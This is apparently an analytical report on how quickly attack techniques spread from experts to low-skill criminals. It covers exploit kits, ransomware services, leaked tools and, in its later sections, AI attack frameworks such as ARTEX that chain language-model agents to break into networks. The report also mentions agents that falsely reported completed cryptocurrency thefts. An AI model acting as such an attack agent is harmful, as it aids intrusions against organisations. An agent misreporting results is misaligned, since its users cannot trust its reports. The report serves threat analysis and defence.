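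The delays above are measured from disclosure, but experts may have had an exploit long before that. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) searched Symantec's records of files downloaded to 11 million computers for malicious programs that had appeared before the flaws they exploited became public. It found 18 flaws that had been exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and ranged from 19 days to 30 months. These are minimum figures because the download records began only in 2008.

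Before disclosure, attackers used 15 of the 18 flaws against fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. The size of the increase is uncertain because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections after it. The increase also may not reflect more attackers, since one person with a kit can attack thousands of computers, and whoever first held an exploit has less reason to use it sparingly once the flaw is public. Still, the pattern is consistent with a technique spreading from careful specialists to the mass market. Of all the exploited flaws in the study's data, 42% came under attack within 30 days of disclosure.

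An exploit can stay private for much longer if its owner rarely uses it. In 2017 RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* examined more than 200 zero-day flaws, dating from 2002 to 2016, that a private research group had collected. According to Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017), the flaws had an average life of 6.9 years, and the public still did not know about 40% of them. SiliconANGLE (2017) reports that a quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter lasted more than 9.5. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection is small and may be unusual, and that it shows when flaws became public, not when a rival found them in secret.

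The two studies' figures differ so much largely because they sampled different sets of exploits. Bilge and Dumitras could only find exploits that somebody had used on ordinary computers, and each use risks discovery. RAND's collection also included exploits that their owners had kept secret.

RAND also measured how long professionals took to turn a known flaw into a working exploit, and the median was 22 days. At that pace, programming would account for only a small part of the 294 days in Allodi's market. Most of the remaining delay probably occurred because developers saw no need for a new exploit or were waiting for somebody to offer one.

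### Why time-to-exploit figures are so much shorter

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, publishes an average "time to exploit", the time from a patch's release to the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives 63 days for 2018–19, 32 for 2021–22 and 5 for 2023. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives −1 day for 2024. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) puts the latest figure, for 2025, at an estimated −7 days, meaning that the first known attack came, on average, a week before the patch.

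These numbers, which people often cite as the time defenders have left, are weak evidence about low-skill attackers. They measure the time to the first attack by anyone in the world, so they are close to an adoption delay and don't measure the spread delay. Kutscher discusses the −7 days in connection with espionage groups that break into routers and other network devices.

According to Help Net Security, at least two groups of attackers exploited a set of flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint server software before a patch existed, and three more did so after the patches came out. The time to exploit would be the same whether those three started a day or a year after the patches, because it measures only how soon the first exploitation happened.

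The average also covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and zero-days lower it. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024) reports that 97 of the 138 flaws in the 2023 data were zero-days and that attackers first used the other 41 after a patch. If attackers exploit one flaw 60 days before its patch and another 46 days after, the average is −7 days, even though anyone who patched the second flaw within six weeks was safe from it. Some of the dates are also estimates because victims often do not disclose them or give only the month, according to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*.

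Even so, the downward trend is probably real. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers exploited 141 newly disclosed flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to the rapid development of attacks on high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in zero-days. They also found that hackers are getting better at using AI to study patches and work out how to attack unpatched computers. That reduces the work needed to develop an exploit, which in the work-averse model shortens the wait for mass attackers too. But nobody has repeated Allodi's measurements for the tools that low-skill criminals rent today, so the size of the change is unknown. The figures of −7 days and 294 days measure different things in different periods, so averaging them would be misleading.

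### What packaging changed

Very few people did the skilled work. RuMarket had 22 exploit vendors over seven years, and half of the kit developers among them supplied more than ten exploits each. They chose the flaws, wrote or bought the code, and kept it working and hidden from antivirus programs. Renters didn't need to know how an exploit corrupts memory, which browser versions it works on, or even which flaw let the payload in.

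The kits removed the technical delay, but other delays remained. Allodi needed some Russian and about six months to get into RuMarket, whose administrators checked that applicants had been active on related forums. They had introduced the checks after Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013, and they later relaxed them. Renters also had to find a payload and traffic, and turn infected computers into money. A beginner could buy much of this, but each purchase took time and carried a risk of fraud or arrest.

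Exploits in cheaper packages on RuMarket were also more likely to appear in large-scale attacks, after controlling for how much they were discussed and how severe the flaw was. Kits, which were the easiest product to use, became cheaper to rent over the period, while prices for exploits bundled with malware rose.

Renters could carry out attacks only as long as somebody maintained the kit. After Paunch's arrest stopped the updates to Blackhole, its customers could move to another kit. But people who had only ever rented kits could not write a replacement when browsers dropped the plug-ins that all the kits relied on.

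## How fast ransomware methods and leaked tools spread

Exploit kits automated the whole break-in. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can charge for the key. It is harder to automate when the victim is a company, because someone usually has to work through the company's network before starting the encryption. The history of ransomware therefore shows how much renting tools helps criminals when part of the job still takes skill. It also includes a method that criminals copied without needing a new program, and several attack tools that became public on a known date.

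### Who does what in an attack

In ransomware as a service, the developer keeps the decryption keys and takes a share of each ransom the affiliates collect. LockBit, one of the largest services for several years, took about 20%. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to attacks and negotiate. Coveware's *Ransomware Payments Fall as Fewer Companies Pay Data Exfiltration Extortion Demands*, which covers the end of 2020, distinguishes open services from closed ones. Open services such as Dharma and Phobos accepted anyone and charged nothing to join. The developers of closed services vetted applicants and sometimes expelled affiliates who performed badly.

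Affiliates often buy access to a network from an access broker, who has already broken in or collected working passwords. In early 2020, a login to a company's remote desktop system, which lets staff control an office computer from elsewhere, sold for as little as $20, according to Coveware's *Ransomware Payments Up 33% As Maze and Sodinokibi Proliferate in Q1 2020* (2020). Employees can sell access too. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) describes a Medusa gang member offering a BBC employee 15% of the ransom for access through a work computer.

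Large gangs need even more people. By mid-2020 the Maze gang relied on specialists in hidden web hosting, data storage, web design and negotiation, according to Coveware's *Ransomware Attacks Fracture Between Enterprise and Ransomware-as-a-Service in Q2 as Demands Increase* (2020).

The median ransom in Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) is $400,000. The developer would get $80,000 of that on LockBit's terms, and an insider would get $60,000 for providing access on Medusa's terms, leaving the affiliate with $260,000. An affiliate who instead bought a password for $20 would keep almost $320,000. Breaking in therefore earns little when access is plentiful, and most of the money goes to whoever does the work inside the network.

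### What an affiliate still has to know

Purchased access usually gets an affiliate into a single computer or account. According to Coveware's *Ransomware Demands continue to rise as Data Exfiltration becomes common* (2020), the attacker then keeps gaining privileges until they control a domain controller, the server that manages accounts across a Windows network, after which theft and encryption are likely to follow within hours or days.

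Much of this was still manual work in 2026. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that attackers moved from one computer to another in 76% of the cases it handled in the second quarter, and that they continued to rely on legitimate administrative tools. An affiliate therefore needs to know roughly what a system administrator knows, and also has to recognise which files the victim would pay to protect.

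Beginners could avoid much of this by choosing small victims. Coveware found that Phobos had virtually no barriers to joining. Its affiliates typically bought a remote desktop login and attacked a small company. At the end of 2020, 71% of attacks through open services hit companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. Low-skill actors already had working ransomware by then, but they mostly used it against easy targets.

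A victim's size is only a rough guide to the attacker's skill. Coveware argued that the rise in ransoms during 2020 did not reflect more sophisticated attacks, because methods that worked on a company of 500 people also worked on one of 50,000.

Attackers' mistakes may be better evidence of their skill level. Late in 2020, several victims reported that attackers had permanently wiped whole clusters of servers. Even the decryption key could not bring the data back, so the attackers had destroyed what they were asking victims to pay for. Coveware suspected that the attackers were inexperienced but could not rule out that these were isolated cases.

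### How much of cybercrime is for sale

If every step of an attack were for sale, a criminal would need only money. In *Plug and Prey*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) tested this idea on eight anonymous online markets, from the original Silk Road to AlphaBay. They listed the components that common criminal businesses need, such as malware, hosting, email lists and ways to turn stolen data into money. They then trained a program to sort about 44,000 listings from 2011 to 2017 into these components and several kinds of consumer goods, and used customer feedback to estimate sales.

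Most components were on sale, but usually in small quantities and a narrow range. Cashing out, mostly through stolen credit card details, accounted for about 93% of the roughly $8.5 million in sales to other criminals. Malware brought in about $58,000 over the whole period, exploits about $18,000 and hosting about $1,200. Ransomware dominated the malware listings, and other kinds that criminals were known to want hardly appeared. The researchers found no listings for three components, including customer support, even when they searched for them by name.

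They explain the pattern with transaction cost economics, a theory of when businesses buy something and when they make it themselves. Strangers can easily trade a standard product, because sellers offer much the same thing and a disappointed buyer can go elsewhere. Custom work requires trust, so criminals tend to do it themselves or commission it from people they know. Many of the listings were also only guides, so buyers still had to do the work themselves.

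van Wegberg and colleagues concluded that ready-made crime was "a spottier phenomenon than previously assumed". Their data leave out much of the best evidence against that conclusion, however, because affiliate programmes don't suit anonymous one-off sales and the most valuable exploits change hands privately. Ransomware services may have grown partly because the components were so hard to buy separately. An affiliate gets the malware, its maintenance and sometimes the negotiation in one arrangement, and pays out of the proceeds.

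Buyers also have to find a seller who will deliver. A follow-up study, *Go See a Specialist* (van Wegberg, Miedema and colleagues, 2020), found that the seller's profile predicted a product's success better than the product's features did. A newcomer who can't tell a reliable seller from a fraud may therefore lose time and money even when the right tool is on sale. A free AI attack framework with public code removes the risk of paying for nothing, although a download can still contain malware.

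### Stealing the data before encrypting it

Victims with good backups could restore their files and ignore a ransom demand, so criminals began copying the data before encrypting it and threatening to publish it. This tactic is the closest precedent for the spread of an elicitation method, because the idea itself was valuable and anyone who heard about it could try it with tools they already had.

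Krebs on Security (2019) quotes Lawrence Abrams, founder of the news site BleepingComputer, as saying that ransomware gangs had threatened for years to release stolen data without ever doing it. Maze, which took that name in May 2019 according to Sophos' *Maze ransomware*, changed this in November, after the security staffing firm Allied Universal missed a deadline to pay. *Allied Universal Breached by Maze Ransomware, Stolen Data Leaked* (Dissent, 2019) reports that the gang published almost 700 MB of the firm's files, which it described as a tenth of what it had taken.

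Experts at the time doubted that many gangs would follow. Vumetric's *Ransomware Attackers Leak Stolen Data* (2019) summarises their reasoning, which was that the method required different skills and so might not become widespread. Coveware's quarterly figures show how wrong that was:

| Quarter | Attacks in which data was stolen | Attacks with a threat to publish data |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2019 | almost none | not given |
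| Q1 2020 | 8.7% | not given |
| Q2 2020 | 22% | 30% |
| Q3 2020 | not given | almost 50% |
| Q4 2020 | not given | 70% |
| Q2 2026 | 76% | not given |

The two columns measure different things. In the second quarter of 2020, 30% of attacks included a threat but only 22% involved a theft, so about a quarter of the threats were bluffs. If the same proportion of attackers bluffed at the end of the year, they stole data in about half of all attacks. If a method is common practice once half of attacks use it, this one took between eight months and a little over a year to get there, depending on the column. The data also cover only companies that hired Coveware. *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, from Coveware's parent company, Veeam, puts the share for 2025 at 94%, so the level in recent years is uncertain but clearly high.

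The first imitators followed within weeks or months. Coveware found that by the end of March 2020, six other kinds of ransomware regularly came with data theft, and by the summer the total was over a dozen. Emsisoft's *Ransomware statistics for 2020* lists Sodinokibi, DoppelPaymer and Clop among the gangs that set up their own websites in the first quarter to publish victims' data.

Several things probably made the method easy to copy. An attacker who already controls a network can steal files with ordinary file-transfer software and cloud storage. Other gangs could learn from Maze's publicity what it had done and that victims took it seriously. Some gangs cooperated directly, and CrowdStrike's *Double Trouble* describes a group that called itself the "Maze Cartel". Affiliates also took the method with them when they changed services. When Maze wound down in late 2020, many of its affiliates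 moved to a new service called Egregor.

Later adopters seem to have scaled up faster. Maze took about six months to publish data from its first 50 victims. Netwalker took three months, Conti six weeks and Egregor three weeks, according to Coveware, which thought Egregor's victim count looked artificially high because it rose so quickly.

### Who was slow to copy it

These figures count attacks, so they do not show when low-skill actors adopted the method. At the end of 2020, Coveware found that closed services were much more likely than others to combine theft with encryption. Affiliates of closed services, who were vetted and generally more skilled, had therefore adopted the method widely within a year, while many users of open services had not. The experts who expected skill to limit the spread were wrong about the industry but may have been partly right about beginners.

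Victim size is another possible explanation, besides skill. A small company may have little data worth publishing, and Maze stole data in 99% of its cases before it began to attack smaller companies, but less often afterward. Low-skill affiliates mostly attacked small companies, so some may have understood the method and decided that it wasn't worth the effort.

More recent data don't show when they caught up. Coveware attributes 17% of cases in the second quarter of 2026 to "lone wolf" attackers, who work outside the ransomware services. Attackers stole data in 76% of all cases, so the lone wolf cases could all be among the 24% without data theft. Lone wolves also aren't necessarily beginners. In 2020 Coveware used the term for groups of one to three people with different specialities, who probably also had ordinary jobs. In 2025 Veeam reported a rise in lone wolves using generic toolkits,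 which fits low skill better but doesn't prove it.

The method has also become technically simpler. Some groups now steal data without encrypting it, which removes one of the more laborious parts of an attack. The exploit for one early campaign of this kind, by the gang Cl0p, reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars (Coveware, *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite*, 2026). The Silent Ransom Group, by contrast, calls law firms and pretends to be their IT support. Its members have also walked into offices and persuaded staff to give them access to a computer. This takes little programming knowledge, but a nervous beginner would probably do it badly.

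Returns fell as the method spread. The share of companies that paid when threatened with a leak fell from 74.8% in the third quarter of 2020 to 59.6% in the fourth. By the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of victims paid when attackers had stolen data without encrypting anything. Later attackers got a method that was easier to use but less profitable. Counting how many attackers use a technique does not measure this decline.

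### Four leaks

The delay after a leak is easier to measure than the delay after a new idea, because a leak has a date. Four well-known cases give five measurements because two parts of Babuk leaked. The delays in the last column are upper limits.

| Tool | First users | Became public | First recorded use by others | Adoption delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirai source code | Its three authors, from August 2016 | 30 September 2016 | By 21 October 2016 | 3 weeks |
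| EternalBlue exploit | The NSA, reportedly for over five years | 14 April 2017 | By 2 May 2017 | 18 days |
| Babuk builder | The Babuk gang, from about January 2021 | Late June 2021 | Late June 2021 | A few days |
| Babuk source code | The same gang | Early September 2021 | Mid-October 2021 | About 6 weeks |
| LockBit 3.0 builder | LockBit's affiliates, from June 2022 | 21 September 2022 | By 28 September 2022 | 1 week |

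**Mirai** took over cameras, routers and other devices that still had their factory passwords, and used them to flood websites with traffic. Three young American programmers wrote it. One of them published the code, apparently to make it harder for investigators to link the program to them. Three weeks later, people using a variant of Mirai to attack Sony's PlayStation network overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic, and made many popular websites unreachable. One of the attackers, a minor at the time, later pleaded guilty in a US court.

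The Dyn attackers had adapted the code, so they were not complete beginners. By late November 2016, less than two months after the code was published, two sellers were advertising the use of a large Mirai network for a few thousand dollars per fortnight. People without the skill to adapt the code could now rent a network from those who had it.

**EternalBlue** exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, a month before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit. The best-known attack that followed, the WannaCry ransomware of 12 May, is poor evidence about low-skill criminals because the US and British governments attribute it to North Korea.

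Criminals who mined cryptocurrency are a better guide to how fast the exploit spread. They installed software that used victims' processors to earn cryptocurrency, so they didn't have to negotiate a ransom. The security company Proofpoint found that one such campaign, Adylkuzz, had begun by 2 May and possibly as early as 24 April, so ordinary criminals were probably using the exploit before WannaCry. By January 2018 another mining operation, Smominru, had infected more than half a million computers.

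Mining is a simple way to make money, but the operators still had to combine the leaked exploit with other software and run the servers that searched for victims. A better date for low-skill access is mid-May 2017, when a version of EternalBlue became available in Metasploit, a free toolkit for security testers. That was about a month after the leak, whereas the NSA had reportedly kept the exploit to itself for five years or more. People with modest skills could have used the exploit from mid-May, but the date doesn't show how many did.

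Babuk comes close to a natural experiment because two versions of the same ransomware leaked about ten weeks apart. The first was the builder, a program that produces ready-to-use ransomware. Within days, somebody was using it to demand about $200 per victim, whereas the original gang had reportedly demanded $4 million from the Washington, DC, police department that spring. The small ransom suggests that the new attacker was an amateur who had the gang's program but lacked its knowledge of whom to attack and how much to demand.

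The source code came out in September. Anyone who had it could alter it but had to compile it themselves, and the first documented campaign using it began about six weeks later. Researchers at Cisco judged that attacker to have low to medium skills. More capable groups also used the code over the next two years, and in 2023 the security company SentinelOne identified ten ransomware families that had used it to attack VMware's server software. The source code therefore took longer to appear in attacks than the ready-made builder, which reached an amateur within days, but it remained useful for longer to people who could program.

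LockBit's builder leaked, reportedly because of a dispute with a developer, three months after the gang launched version 3.0. A small gang called Bl00dy, which had previously relied on other groups' leaked code, was using it within a week. Kaspersky later examined 396 LockBit samples and found that leaked builders had produced 312 of them. Many still had the default settings, which Kaspersky attributed to haste or laziness. These attackers apparently used the tool as they found it, like the phf intruders of 1996, who ran a script without changing what it did.

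All of these leaks are famous because criminals used them. Other leaks attracted little interest. The delays in the table are therefore for useful tools that were easy to run, and malicious actors may take much longer to use a typical leak, or may never use it.

### From spies to criminals

A tool can also pass between owners without becoming public. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (March 2026) described an iPhone exploit kit containing 23 exploits. Google first captured parts of it in February 2025, when a customer of a surveillance company was using it. That summer (in July, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*), a suspected Russian espionage group used the same software on hacked Ukrainian websites to target selected visitors. At the end of the year, Google found the complete kit on many fake Chinese finance websites run by criminals who wanted to steal cryptocurrency.

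Google saw criminals using the kit about ten months after it saw a surveillance customer using it. The real interval could be longer or shorter, because each group may have had the kit before Google noticed. Outsiders don't know how the kit changed hands, although Google thinks a market in second-hand exploits is likely. Without a date for the transfer, the ten months can't be divided into the time before criminals got the kit and the time they took to start using it.

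The kit's targets changed more than the kit itself. The suspected Russian group targeted iPhone users in one area, whereas the criminals attacked any suitable iPhone, anywhere, that visited their sites. The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026) quotes the security company iVerify, which called this the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones. By then the exploits were old and worked only on software versions up to December 2023, so up-to-date phones were safe.

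The criminals do not look like beginners. Their payload could download new modules and had a fallback if its servers went offline. But in one case they deployed a test version, which revealed the kit's internal code names. They could evidently run and extend a tool that they might not have been able to build. Coruna had reached organised crime by the end of 2025, but there is no sign that it had gone further, since Google reported no rental to less skilled customers.

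### Leaking a tool and renting it out

LockBit 3.0 spread first as a service and then through a leak. Affiliates could use the ransomware as soon as the service offered it in June 2022, but they had no access to the builder's code. The builder stayed private until September, when a leak made it available to everyone at once.

Besides the builder, the service gave affiliates a website for publishing stolen data, a reputation that frightened victims and a system for handling payments. Anyone who downloaded the leaked builder had to replace these or do without them. A leak can reach far more people than a service while giving each of them less. The service may therefore be more useful to low-skill actors, provided that it accepts them.

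Police can seize a ransomware service's servers, as they did with LockBit's in February 2024, but they can't recall a leaked builder that people have already copied. Even when a service closes, its affiliates still know how to work inside a network and need only another encryption program. Exploit kit customers lacked those skills and couldn't continue once the kits stopped working. Maze's last attacks on companies came in late September 2020, and by the end of that year Egregor accounted for 12.3% of Coveware's cases.

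By 2026 the ransomware market no longer depended on a few large services. No group accounted for more than 6% of the cases that Coveware handled in the third quarter. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the same quarter and an increase in active groups.

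## How fast AI attack frameworks reached criminals

A ransomware affiliate still has to know how to work through a company's network. AI attack frameworks are supposed to do this for their users. Developers publish them, often for free, for security testers, who break into systems with the owner's permission, but anyone can download them. The spread of HexStrike AI, Villager, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn and ARTEX is therefore the most direct evidence of how fast expert elicitation methods reach criminals.

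### What the framework does and what the user provides

A typical framework has four main parts. A planner breaks the user's goal into smaller jobs. Agents, which are copies of a language model with different instructions, each take one job, such as mapping the target's computers or testing a login page. Tool connections let the agents run ordinary security programs and read the results. A shared memory stores what the agents find, so when one discovers a password, the others can use it. The planner reads the memory, assigns new jobs and continues until it reaches the goal or somebody stops it.

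CyberStrikeAI is an elaborate example. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes an operation that divided its work among 44 agents, from looking for weak systems to reporting on each target.

ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user provides access to one, along with the target, the goal, a server to run the software on, and money for tokens. According to the FBI's notice of 13 November, *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), it works with Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Kimi and other models. Exploit kits needed constant updates from their developers, but a framework improves whenever its user connects a better model. Low-skill actors who already have one installed can try a new model the day it comes out.

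Tokens cost very little. *36 миллиардов токенов и три полезных сертификата* (Antipov, 2026) summarises research by the security company Check Point, which found that one ARTEX user's agents had processed 36 billion tokens in two weeks, at an estimated cost of $700 to $1,500. That is two to four cents per million tokens, compared with about 20 cents in AISI's runs at 50 million tokens. Some attackers avoid paying even that by using stolen access keys for AI models. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports that Amazon found groups using ARTEX to steal these keys, then using the stolen keys to run the search for more.

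### The five frameworks and their dates

HexStrike AI connects language models to more than 150 security tools. It had been on GitHub, a site where developers share code, for roughly a month when Check Point warned about it on 2 September 2025. People on criminal forums were discussing how to use it against flaws that Citrix had disclosed a week earlier in NetScaler, a product that manages companies' network traffic. Some claimed to have broken into systems and offered to sell the access. These claims are weaker evidence than an intrusion an investigator has examined, because sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

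Villager came from a Chinese group called Cyberspike, which uploaded it to a public library of Python programs on 23 July 2025. The security company Straiker counted more than 10,000 downloads in the first two months. Straiker expected criminals to adopt it but did not document an attack that used it.

CyberStrikeAI followed on 8 November 2025. Team Cymru, a company that monitors internet traffic, later found it on a server involved in a campaign against FortiGate firewalls in January and February 2026. Amazon judged the campaign's operator to have low to medium skill. Other people have used it since. Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes a 16-day intrusion into four accounts on Amazon's cloud service, during which the attacker used eight identities.

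Cairn works in much the same way as the others. The data behind The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) begin on 1 June 2026, when Cairn was already online. It may have been released earlier, so this date can't be used to calculate an adoption delay.

| Framework | Published | First recorded misuse | Users | Assessed skill | Scale | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
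| HexStrike AI | About August 2025 | By 2 September 2025 (forum claims) | Unnamed forum members | Not assessed | Unknown | Check Point |
| Villager | 23 July 2025 | None documented by Straiker | Unknown | Not assessed | Over 10,000 downloads in two months | Straiker |
| CyberStrikeAI | 8 November 2025 | January 2026 | A Russian-speaking criminal, later others | Low to medium (first user) | At least 19 organisations in one campaign, October 2026 | Team Cymru, Amazon, The Hacker News |
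| Cairn | Before June 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not assessed | Not established | The Hacker News |
| ARTEX | July or August 2026 | August 2026 | Criminals and state-aligned groups | Mixed | 8,427 exposed consoles by 24 November 2026 | FBI, The Hacker News |

The adoption delay was about a month or less for HexStrike AI, if the forum claims count as misuse, and two to three months for CyberStrikeAI. Both delays are closer to the few days to six weeks for leaked attack tools than to the 294-day median for exploits in kits. That makes sense because, like a leaked ransomware builder, a framework is a finished program that people can run without rewriting. The table omits the private period because the developers' own first use of the frameworks is undated.

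### ARTEX from its release to the FBI's warnings

Sources disagree about when ARTEX appeared. The FBI and *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) give July 2026, while Greig gives August. The FBI reports that the project collected between 1,500 and 2,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) within ten weeks. It left GitHub on 8 October, ten weeks after 30 July, so a release at the very end of July seems likely. The FBI dates malicious use from "at least August 2026", so the adoption delay was no more than two months and probably a few weeks.

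ARTEX became famous later, through a campaign against South Korean financial firms that ran from late September to early October. The attackers took personal information about roughly 67,000 people. On 8 October the developer, who uses the name Autumn-27, removed the code from GitHub and denied responsibility for the attacks, saying the tool was only for authorised testing.

Later that month, Microsoft linked ARTEX to the attack by the state-aligned group Storm-0940 on ConnectWise, whose software IT companies use to manage their customers' computers. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) adds that the group had also tried to use ARTEX to get into other software suppliers. The damage is hard to establish because versions of the FBI's notice differ. According to the FBI's own version, the ConnectWise compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts. The version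 reprinted six days later in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempted sign-ins to those accounts.

On 4 November, India's computer emergency team warned that a group it calls Crafty Falcon was attacking financial and cryptocurrency companies. The group used ARTEX together with CyberStrikeAI and PentAGI, another published framework. Two days later, *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reported Microsoft's finding that attackers were also using ARTEX to look for passwords and keys that programmers had left in their code.

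In its 13 November notice, the FBI warned that some intrusions had gone from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In a second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December, the FBI described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift. "Super intelligence" is the FBI's term for ordinary AI systems of the kind ARTEX uses. According to the notice, the broader AI-driven campaigns date from at least October, and their targets include government and law enforcement.

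Google's reports show the same change over about ten weeks. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) of 8 September described the more forward-looking attackers as only beginning to move from simple prompts to agents. On 30 October, the group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advised companies on recovering from intrusions that were already highly automated. By 16 November, Google was describing a general move to frameworks with several agents, and the title of that month's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said the activity had crossed "a significant threshold".

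A week later McCarthy and Ramati reported "explosive growth" in successful attacks over three weeks. They work for Wiz, a cloud security company that Google owns and that shares findings with Google's threat researchers, so their report is not fully independent confirmation. Both companies also sell protection against such attacks. Still, the FBI, Amazon and Microsoft describe the same trend.

### What the console counts measure

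Most of the evidence about how widely ARTEX has spread comes from counting its consoles, the web pages used to control it. Users have to host the console themselves, and every copy has the same favicon, the small icon in a browser tab. The security company Intezer searched for that icon in Validin's internet scans from 1 June to 24 November 2026. Intezer found 8,427 consoles, 7,596 of which first appeared after the developer removed the code, according to The Hacker News.

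Other companies' counts are much lower, partly because they are earlier and measure different things. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) and Lake's *ARTEX* (2026), which presents a scan by the company Censys, both appeared on 5 November.

| What was counted | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Internet addresses with a console at any time, 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 | The Hacker News |
| Consoles online in the last week of that period | About 4,200 | The Hacker News |
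| Systems that had hosted ARTEX by early November | 2,557 | Check Point |
| Consoles live when Check Point looked | 1,608 | Check Point |
| Hosts with an exposed console, early November | 1,465 | Lake |
| The same, without two blocks of identical hosting | About 815 | Poireault |

None of these figures measures the number of attackers. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server was counted twice. Such moves may be common, since half of the consoles were reachable for eight days or less. Many consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers. Others may belong to people who read about ARTEX in the news, installed it and never attacked anyone. One person can also run many consoles, which may be why about 650 of the 1,465 hosts in the Censys scan were in two blocks of identically configured servers.

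The counts also miss some users, because scanners can't detect a console behind a firewall. The true number of installations could therefore be higher than 8,427, even if the number of attackers is far lower.

Poireault reports that Censys also found at least one other tool it classes as a threat on 155 of the 1,465 hosts, and CyberStrikeAI on 70. People who set up several attack tools on one host are probably more serious than people trying ARTEX out of curiosity. But authorised testers use many of the same tools, so even these 155 hosts aren't all run by criminals.

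The trend is more informative than the total, as long as the share of attackers among console owners didn't change too much. New consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the removal. The spread delay would be about two months if every console belonged to a low-skill criminal, but some clearly didn't. The share of attackers probably fell in October, when news coverage brought in curious people and researchers. The counts show that the software became widely available within three months of its release, but not that criminal use became equally common.

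### Whether beginners were using ARTEX

In the FBI's account, ARTEX allows "threat actors with minimal technical expertise" to run complex attacks on several targets at once. This describes what the software makes possible, and the notice doesn't identify a beginner who did it. The users whom investigators have identified are a mixed group:

| User | Evidence about skill |
|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | State-aligned, active since 2021, so almost certainly skilled |
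| The suspect in the South Korean attacks | Probably a Chinese speaker seeking money, skill not established |
| Crafty Falcon | Used at least three frameworks in successive attacks, skill not established |
| Several groups with links to China, identified by Amazon | Ran a large operation that funded itself with stolen keys, which takes organisation |

This list is biased towards capable attackers, because investigators write about attacks on banks and major software suppliers, not beginners who fail to break into a small online shop. The fairest test would be a random sample of ARTEX users. Check Point came closest, with ten servers whose administrators had accidentally left the framework's whole database open, including their conversations with the agents. These servers were not chosen for the size of their attacks, but they over-represent careless people.

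The operators of these servers mostly set a goal and let the agents work, checking on progress occasionally. According to Antipov, the operator who used 36 billion tokens wanted the certificates that developers use to sign iPhone apps. The agents attacked ten services that sell them and stole more than 300 certificates and their passwords, but only three were usable.

Another operator gave the agents 292 targets and told them to send any cryptocurrency they found to one wallet. After four days the wallet was still empty. Some agents had reported successful thefts because they mistook a positive reply from a website for a completed payment. A person with modest knowledge of cryptocurrency would have checked the wallet's balance or the public record of transactions.

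The agents did better at stealing game accounts. They attacked 13 websites that traded in hacked accounts and found more than 190,000 logins for the game Honor of Kings. About 3.3% of a sample still worked, which suggests around 6,000 accounts were usable. The operation took five days and cost between $180 and $360.

These cases partly support the FBI's statement. The operators needed little expertise to start an attack, and in two of these three campaigns the agents stole something of value. But an attacker who gives brief instructions isn't necessarily a beginner, since an expert may also prefer to let the software do the work. The false reports of success also show that a user without expertise still lacks a way to tell whether an attack worked.

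Three attacks on organisations in Japan involved a similar range of users. TrendAI, the business security arm of Trend Micro, studied the attackers' exposed servers. The Hacker News reports that one attacker used CyberStrikeAI to automate nearly everything, and that its agents tested the defences of at least 19 organisations in October 2026. Another led the work personally and used a language model to help with planning and writing tools. The third, whom TrendAI described as experienced, used AI only to develop tools and scripts. The attacker with the clearest signs of experience therefore delegated the least to AI. If that pattern holds more widely, heavy use of a framework would be weak evidence of low skill, but three cases are too few to establish it.

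By December 2026, ARTEX had certainly reached criminals, some of whom probably could not have built it themselves. The evidence that true beginners commonly used it is suggestive at best.

### A skilled attacker whose agent failed

Criminals can also use agents not designed for hacking. Hermes Agent is a free, general-purpose agent from the AI company Nous Research. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, found a Chinese-speaking attacker using it with a DeepSeek model. The attacker sent commands through the messaging app Telegram and had added instructions for finding and attacking systems.

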